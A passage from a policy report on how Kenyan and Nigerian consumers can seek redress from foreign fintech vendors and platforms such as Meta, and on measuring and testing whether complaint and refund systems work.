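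The claimant also needs the court's permission, called leave, to serve papers on a defendant abroad. Order 5, rule 21 of Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules covers this, and Nigerian High Courts have similar rules. The court will look for a link with the country, such as harm that happened there.

Two employment cases against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, show why a claimant should immediately ask for leave to serve a foreign company abroad. Daniel Motaung reviewed violent and graphic Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor, Sama. He sued both companies over working conditions in May 2022 but got leave to serve Meta abroad only in January 2024, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. His lawyers then served Meta by international courier and email. A group of other moderators asked for leave when they filed their case on 17 March 2023 and got it three days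 later.

### What the Meta rulings decided

Meta argued in both employment cases that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and that Kenyan courts therefore had no power over it. On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals with costs in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The judges held that whether Meta does business in Kenya online, and whether it employed the moderators, are questions of fact that need a full trial.

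Kenya's Court of Appeal refused to end the cases against Meta early, but left Meta free to prove at trial that it has no business in Kenya. Press reports often describe this less precisely as a ruling that Meta can be sued there. The decision still helps claimants, because a foreign vendor can't escape a lawsuit simply by stating that it has no Kenyan office.

Kenya's High Court went a little further on 3 April 2025, when it refused to strike out a petition against Meta in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). Abrham Meareg's father, an Ethiopian professor, was murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts attacked him. Meareg petitioned the court with another Ethiopian and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They claim that Facebook's algorithm spread such content during the war in Tigray. Meta replied that its terms of service send disputes to American courts, and that its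 only link with Kenya was a contractor whose work ended in 2023. Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the petition because it concerned fundamental rights and the work of moderators based in Kenya. He sent it to the Chief Justice, who appoints a bench of at least three judges for such cases.

A customer could use this ruling against a vendor or app maker whose terms require disputes to go to a foreign court, but only if the claim is really about rights, such as privacy. A claim for the return of KSh3,000 would look like an ordinary contract dispute. A vendor that runs a fraud model from abroad has no workers in Kenya comparable to the Nairobi moderators, so the claimant would need other evidence that it does business there, such as fees from Kenyan providers, staff visits or taxes paid in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers pointed to Facebook's Kenyan users, its revenue from them and the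 digital service tax it paid.

The cases have moved slowly since. After the 2025 ruling, Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the court was due to hear arguments on 12 November 2026, nearly four years after the petition, about whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

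In the employment cases, a judge refused to wait for Meta's petition to the Supreme Court (The Eastleigh Voice, *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*). The court then postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026 (allAfrica, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026), and no final judgment appears to have followed. Thirty former moderators have also brought a new claim for KSh3.6 billion, or KSh120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

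In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), campaigners say that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits avoids responsibility. Wallet customers are in a stronger position because the company they have to pursue is licensed and itself owes them the money.

### Collecting a judgment abroad

A claimant who wins should first look for the vendor's money in the claimant's own country. Through garnishee proceedings, courts in both Kenya and Nigeria can order someone who owes money to the losing party to pay the winner instead. In the example above, the wallet company pays its vendor KSh1 million a month, so customers who won KSh5 million from the vendor could collect it from those fees in five months if the contract continued.

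If the vendor has no assets in the country, the claimant has to ask a court in a country where it does to enforce the judgment. Britain's Administration of Justice Act 1920 covers both Kenya and Nigeria, and lets a claimant register a money judgment in Britain within twelve months. It applies only to judgments of superior courts, so a judgment from Kenya's Small Claims Court or a Lagos magistrate doesn't qualify. An English court must also refuse to register a judgment if the vendor neither did business in the country where it was issued nor accepted the authority of the court that issued it. A vendor that stays away from a Kenyan trial can raise this objection later in London.

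American states have their own rules on enforcing foreign judgments. California, where Meta is based, generally enforces money judgments if the foreign court had proper authority over the defendant, but its statute excludes fines and penalties.

Suing a foreign vendor is too expensive for most individual customers, because court permission, service abroad and a second case in London or California would cost far more than a typical wallet loss. It makes sense only for a large group or someone with a very serious loss.

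### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Regulators have more influence than courts over a foreign company that wants to keep its local customers. In July 2024, after a 38-month investigation with the data protection commission (NDPC), the FCCPC ordered Meta and WhatsApp to pay $220 million for discriminatory and exploitative practices against Nigerian consumers (FCCPC). A tribunal upheld the penalty on 25 April 2025 and gave the companies 60 days to pay it, along with $35,000 to the FCCPC (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). Meta threatened to leave Nigeria, but two months after the deadline its services were still running and neither side had said whether Meta had paid (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*).

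The NDPC's own case against Meta ended in a settlement in which the commission reportedly waived its fine. In February 2025 it had ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million for using the data of over 60 million Nigerians for advertising without their explicit consent, among other breaches. Meta challenged the order in the Federal High Court. The two sides signed a confidential settlement on 30 October, and a consent judgment followed on 3 November. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* implies that Meta paid that sum, but WeeTracker's *Secret Meta Deal Saw Nigeria Waive USD 32.8 M Fine* and allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* both report that the commission waived the payment.

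Even the full penalty would have been only about 55 US cents per affected person, and it was not payable to them. The cases show that Nigerian regulators can get a foreign company to negotiate, but not that its users receive anything. A fraud-model vendor with three Nigerian banks as clients also has much less to lose than Meta, so the CBN would probably do better to put pressure on the banks.

### The CBN's June 2026 circular

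A CBN circular of 15 June 2026 may make foreign-owned providers somewhat easier to investigate. It covers banks, mobile-money operators, payment switches and other licensed payment companies, according to THISDAY's *In New Regulatory Masterstroke, CBN Orders Banks, Fintechs to Disclose Beneficial Owners* (2026). The table is based on that report and on Chambers.

| Requirement | Status in early December 2026 | What it changes for a claimant |
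|---|---|---|
| Providers must keep records of the real owners behind significant shareholders and give them to the CBN on request | In force | Little directly, as the information goes to the CBN |
| Providers must store and manage payment data generated in Nigeria inside the country | Full compliance due by 1 January 2027 | A Nigerian court can order access to records without a foreign court's help |
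| A company with over 25% of the market for issuing cards and accounts to consumers may hold no more than 15% of the market for collecting payments for shops, and vice versa | Compliance due by 31 December 2026 | No new claim, but a business may change hands |

The storage rule is the most useful of the three. Suppose a Lagos bank sends each payment to a model in Ireland for a fraud score. From January, the bank will have to hold the payment's amount, time and account details in Nigeria. It is less clear whether the rule covers the score or the vendor's log of how the model reached it, which the customer often needs most. The customer should therefore ask for both by name, not just for "transaction data".

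The ownership rule could help the CBN notice that the same people control two companies, but it doesn't make owners liable for a provider's debts. A claimant can ask a court to order disclosure, but Nigeria's companies registry already has a public register of people with significant control, which anyone can search first.

The market limits apply across a corporate group, so a company can't avoid them by moving customers to a sister company. If a provider sells part of its business to comply, a customer with an open complaint should write to both the seller and the buyer to ask which one will handle it.

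### Can a Kenyan or Nigerian use the EU's product liability rules?

The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover lost money, so it will almost never help a wallet customer. A customer might have a claim if faulty software wiped personal files from a phone, but a court would probably apply another country's law. Under EU choice-of-law rules, the law of the victim's home country normally governs a product claim if the product was on sale there. A Kenyan harmed by an app on sale in Kenya would therefore normally claim under Kenyan law, even in a German court.

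A foreigner can sue a German vendor in Germany, because EU courts accept claims against companies based in their own country whatever the claimant's nationality. This avoids having to enforce a judgment abroad. The claimant would still need a valid claim under Kenyan law and the money for a German lawyer, so suing there suits groups better than individuals.

### App stores as a point of pressure

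None of this helps much against a lender with no licence, no local office and no known address. Such a lender still needs customers to install its app, and most of them do that through Google's store. Google requires proof of the relevant licence or approval for loan apps in Kenya and Nigeria, and it bars loan apps from reading contacts and photos. Anyone can report an app that breaks these rules, and Google can remove it without a court order.

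The borrower's report should name the rule and attach evidence, such as the current official list of lenders without the app's name on it, or a screenshot of the app asking for access to contacts. Reporting the app to the regulator also makes sense, since Google is more likely to act on a request from the CBK or the FCCPC. Removal doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it, refund anyone or stop the lender from sending installation files by text message.

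A claim for damages against Google would be difficult. Its app store doesn't lend the money or normally take a share of repayments, so Nigeria's lending regulations probably don't cover it. A borrower would have a better argument if Google had kept an app in its store after a regulator identified the app as illegal, but no Kenyan or Nigerian court appears to have decided such a case.

Before reporting an app, the borrower should save its store page, including the developer's name, email address and privacy policy. These may be the only public clues to who runs the lender, and they disappear when Google removes the app.

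## Checking whether redress works

Most harmed customers never reach a court or a regulator, and many never complain at all. Providers, regulators and researchers judging a redress system therefore have to start from everyone the automated system harmed, not just those who complained.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmed customers who complain | Complainants divided by everyone harmed | The provider's records miss people who gave up, so this needs a survey or an audit |
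| Share of complaints resolved | Complaints with a final answer divided by complaints received | A rejection counts as a resolution |
| Share of losses returned | Money refunded divided by money lost | One large refund can hide many small unpaid losses |
| Time to release a wrongly frozen account | Median time from block to release, and the time for the slowest tenth | Leaving out accounts that are still frozen makes the provider look faster |
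| Share of automated decisions overturned on review | Decisions changed divided by decisions reviewed | People who ask for a review aren't typical |

Multiplying the first three percentages gives the share of harmed customers who get money. Suppose 10,000 customers lose money and 30% of them (3,000) complain. If the provider resolves half of those complaints (1,500) and pays 40% of the people whose complaints it resolves, 600 people get money, which is 6% of those harmed. Each percentage must be a share of the group before it. If the 40% were a share of all complainants, 12% of those harmed would get money.

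A provider can receive few complaints and pay most of them, yet compensate only a small share of the customers it harmed. Suppose two providers harm the same number of customers, but the first is harder to complain to. Only 10% of its harmed customers complain, and it pays 90% of them. At the second, 60% complain and 40% of those are paid. The first provider compensates 9% of the customers it harmed and the second compensates 24%, but a regulator that ranked them by complaint numbers would put the first ahead.

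The share of losses returned should be calculated both by value and by person. If ten customers lose KSh1,000 each and one loses KSh90,000, refunding only the large loss returns 90% of the money but repays only one of the eleven customers.

Average release times can also mislead if they leave out accounts that are still frozen. Suppose a provider wrongly freezes 100 accounts, releases 80 after one day, and still has the other 20 blocked after 60 days. The average for released accounts is one day. Including the other 20 raises it to almost 13 days, and it will keep rising while they stay blocked.

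The overturn rate is the hardest to interpret. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 50 ask for a review and 20 win, the rate is 40%. That doesn't mean 40% of all refusals were wrong, because people with evidence, such as a receipt, are the most likely to ask. A very low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers always agree with it. Only a review of randomly chosen refusals can show which is true.

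### What Kenyan surveys show

The best national figures come from the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024). Interviewers visited 20,871 households between July and October 2024, 84.6% of those eligible, and statisticians weighted the answers to represent everyone aged 16 and over (Central Bank of Kenya, *2024 FinAccess Household Survey Launch Presentation*, 2024).

Among mobile-money users, 9.8% reported losing money, and accidental sending accounted for 70% of the losses. In the survey's 2019 edition, the share was 8.4%, but phone and text fraud accounted for 70% of cases, according to Blackmon, Mazer and Warren in *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report*. The change in cause is so large that it may partly reflect differences in how the two editions sorted the answers.

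The 2024 survey also covered whether providers had resolved customers' problems. Banks had the highest resolution rate, at 70.7%, and pension providers the lowest, at 36.8%, so mobile money falls somewhere between. The results don't show whether anyone got money back.

The main source for that is the *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, a smaller survey by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,000 users of digital finance in markets in Nairobi, Mombasa and two rural counties. The sample isn't nationally representative. For example, half of it is urban, compared with a quarter of users nationally.

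Of the people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or poor service in the past year, 43% sought redress, and 41% of those who did recovered some or all of their money. This suggests that about 18% of those who lost money got any of it back (43% × 41%).

The 18% is a rough estimate. The 41% is based on about 165 people, because a third of the sample had sought redress and half of their cases involved lost money. With sampling error alone, the true figure for similar users could be between about 33% and 49%. The 41% and 43% also cover slightly different losses, because the 43% excludes money sent to a wrong number, the most common reason for seeking redress. Someone who recovered KSh50 out of KSh5,000 also counts as a success.

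Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In the same survey, 68% of redress seekers were satisfied with the outcome, well above the share who recovered money, partly because half of the cases didn't involve a loss. About 36% of redress seekers paid for airtime, travel or similar costs, at an average of $3.09 (roughly KSh400), which is about a sixth of the median fraud loss of $19.

### Did 68% or 32% lose the money for good?

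Innovations for Poverty Action's *Financial Consumer Protection Surveys Kenya 2025* gives inconsistent figures for how many people couldn't recover money sent to a wrong number, so the figure needs checking before anyone quotes it. Eighty per cent of payment users had sent money to a wrong number at some point. The first edition (2025) reported that 68% of them couldn't recover it. The July 2026 edition changed this to 32% on the page about wrong numbers, but left 68% in the summary and kept the heading "Most are not able to recover the funds" above the new figure.

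The two numbers add up to 100, so someone probably swapped "able" and "not able". The lower figure seems more likely to be right, because it is the one somebody went back and changed. It also fits the rest of the survey better. In 2021, 35% of users had sent money by mistake within a year. In 2025, only 10% had lost money in a year for reasons other than fraud, fees or agents, mostly by sending it to wrong numbers. If people still make this mistake about as often, most of them must be getting their money back. IPA has published the survey data, so a researcher can count the responses to settle the question.

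If two thirds of senders recover their money, Safaricom's reversal process works for most people and regulators should concentrate on fraud, but if only one third do, the process needs replacing.

### What the Nigerian survey shows

Mwesigwa, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Protection in Digital Financial Services*, interviewed 3,780 users at markets in 24 Nigerian states between February and April 2024. This sample isn't representative either, as almost half held a degree or diploma, compared with 6% of users in a national survey.

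Of customers who had a problem in the past year, 54% had done something about their biggest one, usually by going to the provider or an agent. Providers resolved 61% of problems overall, but only 44% of those where money was missing or stolen from an account, and a third of those that involved losing money. In about a third of cases the customer gave up. The average loss was $7.40, and customers spent $1.30, about a sixth of that, trying to put the problem right.

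Multiplying 54% by a third gives 18% for Nigeria, which matches the Kenyan figure only by coincidence. The Nigerian figure counts problems resolved, not money returned, and people probably act more often when they have lost money than when an agent has overcharged them.

Neither survey measured how quickly providers release frozen accounts or how often reviewers overturn automated decisions. No regulator in either country appears to publish those figures.

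### What regulators' complaint numbers leave out

Regulators see only a small fraction of the harm. In the Kenyan survey, 33% of people who used mobile loans, overdrafts or similar credit had experienced harassment by debt collectors in the past year. Blackmon and colleagues put the number of digital-finance users in Kenya at 30.8 million, and about 40% of their sample used overdrafts. If the sample were typical, debt collectors would have harassed about four million people in a year. The data protection commissioner had received 9,061 complaints by January 2026, across all industries over several years. Even if the survey overstates harassment tenfold, fewer than one harassed borrower in 40 complained to the commissioner.

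Nigeria's consumer protection commission (FCCPC) resolved 9,091 complaints between March and August 2025 and recovered over ₦10 billion, according to Leadership's *Consumer protection commission resolves 9091 complaints, recovers N10bn*. Banking drew the most complaints, 3,173, often about loan deductions and account charges. The recovery averages ₦1.1 million per complaint, so a few large cases probably account for most of it. The total records money returned to customers, which few other official figures do. But it covers 30 sectors, and the number of complaints resolved shows little about how well redress works without the number received and the amounts people had lost.

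Kenya could publish better figures almost immediately, because payment providers already report their complaints to the central bank every month. If those reports also included the number of complainants paid, the amount they claimed and the amount they received, they would provide most of the data needed for the measures.

### Reading Nigeria's fraud figures

Nigerian officials often cite the 51% fall in reported fraud losses, from ₦52.26 billion in 2024 to ₦25.85 billion in 2025, as evidence that customers are better protected.

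Nigeria's payment fraud losses fell 51% in 2025, mostly because the 2024 total included one very large case. That fraud, at a single institution, cost ₦31.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria Payment Fraud Losses Fall 51%; CBN Sets Provider Security Rules* (2026). Without it, losses would have been about ₦21.2 billion in 2024 and risen 22% in 2025. Losses in 2025 were also well above the ₦17.67 billion reported for 2023 in The Guardian Nigeria's *Digital payment fraud drops 51% to N25.85b, Lagos accounts for 63%*. The CBN describes the large case as an internal fraud of ₦30 billion, so much of the 2024 total may never have been customers' money.

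Attempted fraud came to ₦86.36 billion in 2024 and ₦37.57 billion in 2025, according to CBN figures in Legit.ng's *CBN Exposes Massive Banking Fraud as N134bn Disappears*. Fraudsters therefore took 61% of the money they tried to steal in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

The number of reported cases fell much less, from 70,111 to 67,518, or about 4%. The head of NIBSS also warned that some institutions had reported no fraud, Anuforo writes. Three large banks' own reports suggest that many cases are missing from the national count. Access Bank, GTCO and UBA together recorded 47,850 incidents in 2025, according to TechCabal's *Three of Nigeria's biggest banks lost $1.56 million to fraud in 2025*. That is 71% of the national count. But they lost only ₦2.13 billion, according to Legit.ng's *Three Nigerian Tier-1 Banks Lose ₦2.13 Billion to Fraud*, or 8% of national losses.

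On these numbers, the average case cost about ₦45,000 at the three banks and ₦1.2 million at all other institutions. The bank groups may count some incidents that NIBSS doesn't, such as those at foreign subsidiaries. But the most likely explanation for such a large gap is that many other institutions report big frauds and leave out the small ones that ordinary customers suffer.

The Nigerian survey also suggests that official figures undercount fraud. One per cent of respondents had lost money to fraud in the past year. If the same share of the 66 million people with a bank verification number lost money, there were 660,000 victims, nearly ten times the number of reported cases. The estimate is crude because it rests on about 38 victims in an unrepresentative sample, but the true number would have to be far lower to match the official count.

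None of the official fraud figures measures how much customers got back. Anuforo points out that fraud losses, prevented fraud, recovered funds and refunds are different measures. The CBN's target of responding to fraud within 30 minutes, which Ujah reported in January, measures only speed. *Fraud follows fintech*, in AB magazine, describes a more promising source of data, a CBN instruction that NIBSS should debit banks that receive stolen money and can't show they did proper checks. NIBSS could publish how much it has debited and how much of that reached the victims.

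### A trial that nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published randomised trial of a better complaint channel for either country. A trial would be fairly cheap to run. When customers phone to report a loss, the provider could randomly choose half to receive a text with their complaint number, the provider's deadline and where to complain next, followed by a free call a week later. The other half would get the usual service. After two months, researchers would compare how much money each group had recovered.

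If 41% normally recover something and the new service raised this to 50%, a trial would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider probably receives that many reports in a day.

### Four tests

Tests can show directly what the system does, while surveys depend on what people remember and complaint statistics depend on what providers record. The thresholds below are suggestions unless a law sets the limit, and whoever runs the tests should settle on them before seeing any results.

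| Test | Size | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 100 double debits and failed payments, plus 50 wrong-number transfers | Any refund that misses the legal deadline for answering a complaint, or any wrong-number money that the recipient can withdraw an hour after the report |
| Trial complaints | 300 for each channel or language | More than 5% without an acknowledgement in 24 hours, or a success rate more than 10 points below the best channel |
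| Frozen accounts | 200 chosen at random | More than 5% that waited over 24 hours for a person to look, or any that reviewers clear and the provider doesn't release within a day |
| Decision logs | 100 past decisions, half from before the last model change | Any decision that the provider can't reproduce |

For the planted errors, the provider's engineers create mistakes in volunteers' accounts, using the provider's money and without telling the complaints staff. Half of the volunteers complain and half do not. Nobody should have to report a double debit, because the provider can find it in its own records. If the provider finds fewer than nine in ten of the unreported errors by itself, that should also count as failure. The CBN could look for the same problem on a larger scale. *Senate set to intervene for bank customers* (Ogundapo, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Nigeria's Senate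 asked the CBN to audit a backlog of account charges, citing duplicate charges and unauthorised deductions.

In the wrong-number test, a second volunteer plays the recipient and tries to withdraw the money an hour after the mistake is reported. The test checks whether the provider protects the money once it knows of the mistake, as Kenya's High Court required of KCB. Even if all 100 planted debits and failed payments are refunded on time, the real failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

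Every trial complaint uses the same script about the same small loss. Callers file it in Swahili, Kikuyu, Dholuo or Somali in Kenya, and in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Pidgin in Nigeria, by app, by basic phone and in person. Many complaints systems are designed for customers who can read a text message, but in the Central Bank of Kenya survey, 81% of people who had never been to school couldn't read a typical message about transaction costs. The test needs 300 complaints per channel to reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from chance. Callers should spread their complaints over several weeks and withdraw them afterwards, so that real customers don't wait longer.

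The sample of frozen accounts must come from the full list of blocks, because complaint files leave out customers who gave up without complaining. Two reviewers who don't know the fraud score should judge each case separately. If they often disagree, the provider's rules are too vague to apply fairly. Even a good fraud model flags mainly honest payments, so finding that most blocked customers were honest doesn't by itself show that the provider failed, but leaving them blocked does.

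For the log test, an auditor picks the decisions and the provider runs each one again with the model version, data and threshold it used originally. The score and the action should match the record. A provider that fails can't explain its decisions to a customer, a regulator or a judge. Passing doesn't show that a decision was right, since a wrong credit record produces the same wrong refusal every time. The auditor should also trace the data behind ten of the decisions to its source, and count as a failure any error that the customer had already reported.
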